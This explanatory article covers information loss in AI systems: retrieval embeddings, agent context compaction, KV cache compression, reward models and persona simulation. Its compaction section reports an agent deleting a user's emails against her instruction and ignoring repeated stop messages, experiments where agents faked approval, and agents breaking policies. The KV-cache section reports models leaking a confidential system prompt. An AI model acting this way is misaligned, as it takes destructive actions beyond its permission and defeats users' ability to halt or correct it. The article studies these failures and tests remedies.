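Shah and colleagues list negation, along with exact matching, among the details that systems often lose when they compress a text into one vector. A single vector can still represent simple cases of negation. Let the first number in a vector stand for "hotel" and the second for "pool", so that a hotel with a pool is (1, 1) and one without is (1, 0). If the model embeds the query "hotel without a pool" as (1, −1) and scores hotels by dot product, the hotel with a pool scores 0 and the one without scores 1, which is the right order. If the model misses the negation and produces (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, and the hotel with a pool ranks first. This error comes from how the model encodes the query, so better training could correct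 it.

A cross-encoder handles negation better because it reads the query and the document together, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. But it can't process documents before the query arrives, so searching 50,000 documents would mean running the network 50,000 times for every query. Systems therefore usually use embedding search to pick a short list and the cross-encoder only to reorder it, so the cross-encoder can't recover a document that the embedding search missed.

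Multi-vector systems can prepare document vectors in advance, but they need more storage than single-vector systems. At 128 numbers per token, a 500-token document takes 64,000 numbers, about 62 times as many as a single vector of 1,024. ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, reduces the storage by recording each vector as a reference to one of a shared set of vectors, plus a small correction. Shah and colleagues report that its storage needs are competitive with those of single-vector models.

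### What users of an assistant notice

An assistant that uses retrieval usually passes only the top few documents to its language model. If the search misses a relevant document, nothing in the model's input shows that it exists. Suppose someone asks which suppliers have recalled a product, and two reports in the collection each name a different supplier. If the search returns only one report, the assistant may name only that supplier and cite the report correctly, so checking the citation wouldn't reveal the omission.

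A missed document is still in the collection, so another search may find it. Its vector may even contain the relevant detail, since programs can often reconstruct a text from its embedding (a later section covers this). In that case, the search missed the document because its inner product with the query ranked it too low.

In VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, the LIMIT researchers describe a system consistently returning only one of several relevant documents as a clear sign of the geometric limit. This pattern is a good reason to investigate, but weak models, unusual text and large numbers of documents can also cause it. Operators can check for the pattern with questions whose full set of relevant documents they already know.

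The researchers recommend hybrid search, which combines embeddings with other methods such as keyword search. The LIMIT results support this, because keyword search was almost perfect with the original wording and embeddings worked better with synonyms. For a question with several conditions, a system can also search for each condition separately and keep the documents that appear in every list, provided the lists are long enough. If the collection fits in the model's context window, the model can read every document instead of searching, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the 46 profiles.

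## How agents lose instructions when their context is summarised

An agent that replaces its conversation with a summary may keep no other copy of what the user said, so anything the summary omits may be lost for good. Several studies in 2026 found that such summaries usually keep the task but often drop instructions about how to carry it out, such as "don't delete anything until I approve". It is less certain how often agents then do something forbidden, which depends largely on what they would have done without the instruction.

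### How compaction works

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email program or a code editor, to carry out a task. A program called the scaffold runs the model's commands and adds the results to the conversation. The model receives the whole conversation at every step, so its input keeps growing. The input can't exceed the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

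Compaction frees up space by replacing earlier context with a shorter summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the conversation after each step.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, the scaffold asks a model to summarise the work so far.
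3. The scaffold discards the conversation and starts a new one from the summary. It usually keeps the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.
4. The agent continues from the summary. When the context fills up again, the next summary builds on the previous one.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarised conversations of about 100,000 tokens, which were on average 182 times as long as their summaries. The summaries of 10,000-token conversations were roughly the same length as those of the longer ones, so a longer conversation has to lose more.

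Suppose a user asks an agent which duplicate photos to delete from an archive of 8,000:

| In the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a list of duplicates to delete | Goal: clear duplicates from the photo archive |
| The user adds, "Do nothing until I approve" | (nothing) |
| The agent checks 5,000 photos and finds 412 duplicates | 5,000 of 8,000 photos checked, 412 duplicates found |
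| The agent plans to check the other photos | Next: check the last 3,000 photos and finish the clean-up |

The user now writes "continue". Before compaction, this would have meant making more suggestions, but now the agent could reasonably follow the summary by deleting the 412 photos. A conversation with another user who wanted duplicates deleted straight away could have produced the same summary. The two conversations are then merged inputs, and the agent can't tell which user it is working for. Before compaction, the model could look up the instruction through attention, so no single hidden state had to hold it.

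### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported a case like this on 23 February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Her screenshots show four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them telling the agent to stop, while it kept issuing commands.

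It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. In an apology quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails". Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number deleted at over 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails, without giving a number.

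Yue herself attributed the incident to compaction. She wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the summary the agent worked from. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed something.

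When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes. This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction. But losing the instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

### A test with an artificial inbox

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an inbox of 460 emails to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. The scaffold summarised the conversation when it reached 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw.

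In 20 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each session from its summary five times, each time with a different neutral message, such as "Keep going." The agent deleted emails in 30 of these 100 continuations.

Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations from summaries that had lost it (37%), and in 2 of the 25 from summaries that had kept it (8%). Five summaries are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is in the direction Yue's explanation predicts.

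When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In some of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The instruction was in the context, so something other than its absence caused these deletions. The summary may have contributed by changing the task. In one session, for example, the task was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails and spam.

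### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test of what they call side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent may do a task without changing its goal. They wrote 15, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and added one to the first user message of each conversation. They used 50 conversations from each of three settings. GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

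The average summary or shortened context kept the constraint 17% of the time, but the results varied widely:

| How the context was shortened | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's summary prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summary prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Anthropic's summary prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
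| GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's summary prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini's conversations were also longer, at about 220,000 tokens.

OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which probably explains its advantage in two of the settings. The chat setting is the least natural, because the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations on related topics. A summary might leave out an early instruction because it seems to belong to a finished conversation, although each constraint began with "For the rest of this session". The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

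To measure the effect on behaviour, they let a model respond freely, with access to tools, in situations covered by six of the constraints:

| What the model received | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| Full conversation without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full conversation with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of the conversation with the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary followed by the constraint | 99.7% |

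After compaction, the model complied only slightly more often than if the user had never stated the constraint. Even with the full conversation, it failed to comply about a quarter of the time, so avoiding compaction is not enough to make a model follow an early instruction. Putting the constraint after the summary worked better than leaving it at the start of a long conversation.

### Why benchmarks miss the loss

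Salle and colleagues tested larger models on three long tasks: reproducing research papers in code, rewriting a program from its documentation and a copy the models could run but not read, and training a small language model. The researchers triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

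The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on research papers when it compacted more often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only a few tasks and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

The summaries preserved the rules for the programming task much less well. The prompt forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything other than an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, the model has no source for restoring it in the next one.

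Some of this increase may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also compacted most often at the lowest threshold, so it probably wrote a large share of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summary dropped 19% of them overall, but the rate depended on what the constraint was about:

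| Kind of constraint | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

Constraints on how to work and what not to touch therefore disappeared about six times as often as feature requirements. A second, stricter AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5%, with the same broad difference between the categories. Both loss rates are far below those found by Wang and colleagues, who used different models and tested only side constraints, in artificial conversations. Their 17% retention rate is a poor estimate of retention in current coding agents.

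Benchmarks miss this loss because the agent can recover most of what it needs from files. If a summary omits that a program needs a search button, the agent may find the button in its unfinished code or read about it in the documentation. But obeying an instruction like "don't change the payment code" leaves no trace in the files, so the instruction exists only in the conversation. The summaries therefore mostly keep information that the agent could partly recover anyway, and more often drop information that it can't.

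Most scores also measure the finished work, not whether the agent followed the rules while producing it. When Salle and colleagues assigned a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while ordinary scores stayed flat. Compaction may not have caused the violations, because runs with more compactions were also longer and gave the agent more chances to break a rule.

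### When a lost rule changes behaviour

Salle and colleagues tested whether agents break a rule more often when the summary drops it, and found no clear effect. In the programming task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), counting only constraints that became relevant again. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had done so before the first compaction.

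*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much larger effect by using tests in which the rule would matter. Each of the nine tests stated a policy, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that would break the policy. None of the seven models broke the policy when they had the full conversation. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of the tests, compared with 47% when they had never been given the policy.

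The effect depended strongly on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own policies but by only 6 for general safety norms. Some examples:

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Don't delete data from a live database | 14 points |
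| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |

The effect may be smaller for safety rules because models learn in training to refuse requests such as disclosing a social security number, and so may refuse even if the summary omits the rule. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that summaries keep safety rules more often. Models don't learn one company's spending limit in training. When a conversation with a rule and one without it produce the same summary, the agent falls back on its usual behaviour, which is right for the social security number but wrong for the spending limit.

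Chen also changed the summary while keeping the rest of the test the same. GLM-5.1 followed the policy every time with the full conversation, but broke it 60% of the time with a summary that left the policy out. Putting the policy back into that summary reduced violations to zero. On the five organisational policies, GLM-5.1's violation rate was 7% with its own summaries and 53% with summaries written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the low rate depended on how GLM-5.1 wrote its summaries.

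This is good evidence that a missing policy can cause violations. But the 30% isn't an estimate of how often violations occur in practice, because Chen chose requests that conflict with the policies, and in ordinary work a forgotten rule may never become relevant. Chen also set a tight limit on summary length. Lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

### Deleting stored attention data

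Some systems save memory without rewriting the text. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a key, which helps determine how much attention later positions give the token, and a value, which contains the information they draw from it. The system stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. KV cache compression deletes some of them.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on two open models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. As with compaction, deletion weakened some instructions much more than others. In one experiment, the system prompt began with a rule not to reveal its contents, followed by a task instruction. Under most methods, the models still followed the task instruction well at high compression, but they increasingly revealed the prompt when asked. At very high compression they revealed less,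 because they had lost too much of the text to repeat it.

One cause is that the methods often deleted more of one instruction than of the other. Suppose a 100-token confidentiality rule comes before a 100-token task instruction, and the system can keep only half of the tokens. A method that keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96 retains 4% of the rule and 96% of the task instruction. When Chen and colleagues put the task instruction first, performance on that instruction fell quickly instead.

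The researchers tried two repairs. One deletes the same fraction of each instruction, which in the example would keep 50 entries from each. The other protects selected words of the confidentiality rule from deletion. They averaged task performance and the reduction in leaked text into one score, which could rise by at most 1. Both repairs raised this score by 0.17 to 0.22 for the method in the example, but by at most 0.12 for the other four methods. The repairs require someone to mark where each instruction begins or which words matter, and the researchers tested them only on fixed prompts, not on conversations that keep growing.

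A user can read a compaction summary and notice that an instruction is missing. With KV cache compression, the instruction stays in the visible prompt even if the model has lost most of the instruction's cache entries. The loss may be less complete than when a summary omits an instruction, because the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted ones were still available, so they may contain some of the same information.

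### Repairs for compaction

Asking the model to keep constraints when it summarises helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's summary prompt with an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, both open models.

Users can also make an instruction more likely to be kept by giving it later in the conversation. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the last message. Calling an instruction important also helped, as did repeating it, although the benefit of repeating it levelled off by about 30 repetitions.

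Compacting earlier has mixed effects. Some methods kept about 90% of constraints when the tool-use conversations were only 10,000 tokens long. But a scaffold that compacts earlier also compacts more often, and Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

A more reliable approach is to keep constraints out of the summarising step. In one version, which Chen calls constraint pinning, the scaffold stores each policy separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was in the full conversation. Pinning still worked when the scaffold added 15 unrelated rules. But it needs an explicit rule to copy, and the agent may not follow that rule. In the inbox experiment, 13 continuations included deletions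 even though the instruction had been repeated.

Scaffolds can sometimes achieve the same effect by leaving part of the conversation unchanged. In Chen's tests, violations did not increase when the policy was in a preserved system prompt, but they rose by 50 points when it was in a user's message. Keeping the oldest message also prevented violations, but in these tests that message contained the policy, so this method would not protect an instruction the user gives later.

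Wang and colleagues tried to find such instructions automatically. A small language model reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the test constraints. With the list attached, models answering questions with two possible answers chose the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

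Results may be worse in practice, because the test constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which made them easy to recognise. The small model is also instructed to ignore anything that applies only to the current task, so it might skip Yue's request to wait for approval. The inbox experiment didn't test whether it would. The method adds new constraints and filters out duplicates, but its description includes no step for removing constraints that a user later withdraws.

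Salle and colleagues tested a different fix, in which the scaffold saves the full conversation to a file before each compaction and gives the file's location in the summary. The agent could then look up what the summary left out, but scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't show whether agents recovered forgotten rules. An agent that has lost an instruction may have no reason to search for it.

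A short file of rules is more useful if the agent reads it after every compaction. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her approval rule into a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. But the agent can still fail to follow the rule. For an instruction like hers, the scaffold could instead block the delete command until the user confirms it, whatever the summary contained. The inbox experiment had no such check on the command. A block like this works for actions that a program can recognise, but it can't enforce an instruction such as "check your sources before you answer".

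## Reward models that give one score for people who disagree

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. A second network, the reward model, condenses those judgements into one score per answer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. When people disagree, the score can't show whether an answer is fairly good for everyone or excellent for some and useless for others. Reward models that predict a range of scores recover some of this information. But people's choices between two answers often don't reveal which one has the higher average value. In a 2026 study, fitting separate preferences to each user brought no improvement.

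### From choices to a score

Annotators read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores. If two answers a and b have the scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that someone chooses a is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% probability. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected).

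The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty normally keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice, how strongly they felt or why they made it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from that input.

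### How a slight preference can outvote a strong one

Suppose two groups of people value two answers differently:

| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 45% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.945 |

If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 55% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into a nearly fixed choice. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.20/λ). If λ = 0.05 and the two answers were equally likely at first, the language model gives A 98% of the time. The second group almost always gets an answer that is worthless to them, while the first group gains only 0.1.

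Suppose instead that the first group values A at 1.0 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0.9 and B at 1.0. A again wins 55% of the comparisons, but now it also has the higher average value, 0.955 against 0.45. The two populations are merged inputs because they produce identical data, so no method that receives only the choices can pick the better answer for both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank answers by average value.

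Real people choose less consistently, especially when their preferences are weak, so their choices carry information about how strong those preferences are. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, with their values multiplied by a constant β. A larger β makes choices more consistent. In the first example with β = 5, the first group chooses A only 62% of the time because they hardly care, while the second group chooses B more than 99% of the time. A then wins only 35% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours B. A wins most comparisons only when β exceeds about 23.

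*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far alignment methods can fall short of the best achievable average value under this assumption. It divides that best value by the average value a method achieves, and takes the highest ratio over all populations. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2. At β = 5, any method therefore gives some population only about 40% of the value it could have had. For RLHF, the worst ratio is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the language model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

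An alternative called Nash learning looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. It keeps the worst ratio at about β/2, but it wouldn't help in the first example with perfectly consistent choices, because A beats B in a vote.

### Why the score amounts to a Borda count

When there are more than two answers, an answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

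Add a mediocre answer C to the first example, with a value of 0.5 to everyone. The table shows how often each answer wins if choices are perfectly consistent:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Adding C helps because it shows that the second group ranks A last. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Borda count can also put answers in the wrong order when a simple majority would get every pair right, by preferring the answer with the higher average value.

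The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45%, and A would win with 55%.

The scores do match the order of average values when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what can happen when it doesn't with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

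### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

Among the disagreements examined by hand, answer length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth involved prompts with more than one valid reading. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects different preferences rather than careless labelling.

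Standard reward models' scores hardly reflect this disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, then measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it averaged 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for an agreed tie.

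Training on every individual vote makes the gaps between scores smaller, but a small gap can mean either that everyone finds the answers about equally good or that half the annotators love one answer and half love the other.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

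P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A second version assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list.

They tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. The criterion behind each label is hidden context because the reward model doesn't receive it. They then compared the scores of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules.

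| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

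The cautious versions rank answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution instead of its average. Predicting a distribution reduced the problem only when combined with this cautious ranking. A detailed harmful answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so the bottom 1% of its distribution is low. These results describe the reward models' rankings, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

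The predicted distributions also showed that the labels were mixed. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and only 53% with both. In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, distributional models were also better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, raising AUROC by 0.16 (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

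But comparisons alone can't determine the spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. For example, if 84% of people would place an answer above 0 and 16% would place it above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5.

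A small reward model trained on MultiPref with extra labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower, 58.2% against 59.3%. The Bradley-Terry model didn't receive the extra labels, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from information about good answers in DeepSeek's labels rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

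A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits mild disagreement better than a split between two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose score distribution can have several peaks. The model turns random noise into a score in small steps, much as image generators produce pictures, and running it repeatedly gives a sample of scores.

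They tested it on individual HelpSteer2 ratings, where 24.3% of answers received both low and high marks for helpfulness. The model's scores formed several peaks for 63.2% of these answers, but also for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, so several peaks are an unreliable sign of disagreement. Correctness ratings were about as polarised, at 24.2%, although correctness is much less a matter of taste. This suggests that some of the polarisation comes from annotators' mistakes.

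A language model trained with this reward model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two single-score reward models. However, Wang, He and colleagues averaged the sampled scores before using them, which removed the peaks. The small gain therefore doesn't show that keeping the disagreement improves a language model.

### Several reward models, or one for each user

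Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models and give them different weights, aiming for the total weight of the models that favour an answer to match the share of people who prefer it. In the first example, a model with weight 0.55 that favours A and another with weight 0.45 that favours B match the votes exactly.

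On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single fixed ranking could. The comparison counts only which answer each model ranks higher. A single Bradley-Terry model could also express a 55% probability through the gap between its two scores, but a language model trained to maximise that model's score would still learn to give A.

Halpern and colleagues suggest training one language model for each reward model. If the system picks one of these language models at random according to the weights, the average value in the first example is 0.73, which is better than always giving A but worse than always giving B. If users can choose the model that suits them, everyone gets an answer worth 1.0. The reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes.

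If the data records who made each choice, a reward model can instead learn each person's preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's preferences into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. The paper tests this on the PRISM dataset and on 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, half of whom had made at least 225 choices.

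On Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64% of choices correctly, and the shared part did about 3 percentage points better. The personal parts changed accuracy by 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fitting a personal part for new users from five choices each lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

The method did work on artificial users with opposing preferences. The preferences fitted to one user predicted that user's choices 40 points better than those fitted to another user. But the artificial users' preferences were designed to be readable from the hidden states. For the real users, Eldagla and colleagues used fixed hidden states from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone. Those states may barely encode the features people disagree about, in which case weighting them differently for each person wouldn't help.

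Giving reward models descriptions of users has also had mixed results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles lowered a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%, but raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter one from 57.5% to 60.3%.

### Models that speak for a social group

Some researchers and companies replace survey participants with language models told to answer as a member of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4, with 100 answers from each model for each identity and question. People answered as themselves or imitated a group they didn't belong to.

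The researchers used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations. The table shows how many comparisons, across all four models, put the models significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Identity | What life is like for the group | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
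| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

For example, when GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. On a five-point scale summarizing the answers, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points. GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers while people rated their own, so the scale may exaggerate the difference, but comparisons of the full text also showed less variety. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Using a typical name instead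 of a label such as "Black woman" often brought answers closer to those of Black participants.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the outsider's perspective to training text that often names a group when someone else is writing about it and seldom states the author's own identity. They say the lack of variety comes from a training loss that favours the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce the variety of its training text. Later training to maximise a single score is another plausible cause, since it rewards giving the best-scoring answer every time.

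The researchers tested models from 2023, so their results don't show how current models behave. They expect newer models to have the same problems if developers train them in the same way.

### When one policy has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't depend on the user. For example, a developer may need one rule about which dangerous requests a model refuses, even if users disagree about it. A single policy can also serve people with different preferences well. In the first example, always giving B would do this, but the reward model misses B because its data shows which answers people chose and not how strongly they preferred them.

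Ratings would supply that information, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average value. But averaging treats one person's 1.0 as equal to another's, and it gives more influence to people who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Detailed models of users also have drawbacks. To serve low-income students better, the college chatbot would have to record or infer their income, which they may want to keep private. A reward model fitted to one person's approval may favour answers that flatter that person or repeat what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*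 (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, does not recommend adapting models to every preference.

Many of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found can be resolved without a user profile or a vote. If a prompt has two valid readings, the model can ask which one the user means, and a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for it. But the researchers also found that evaluations that use a language model as the judge unfairly penalise models for asking clarifying questions, so developers who rely on those evaluations have a reason to train models not to ask them.

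## How to find out which distinctions a model has erased

Most of the blind spots described so far were found because someone suspected that a model missed a particular distinction and tested for it. No test can list everything a model misses, because there are countless distinctions, and most don't matter. An audit therefore starts with the distinctions the task depends on. A few dozen examples can show whether a system's outputs reflect a distinction. If they don't, finding out why usually requires access to the system's internals, and the methods for examining those have blind spots too.

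### A procedure in five steps

1. List the distinctions the task needs. Anything that would change the right answer belongs on the list.
2. Write minimal pairs for each distinction, meaning two inputs that differ only in that respect.
3. Test the outputs. Run both inputs and count how often the answer changes as it should.
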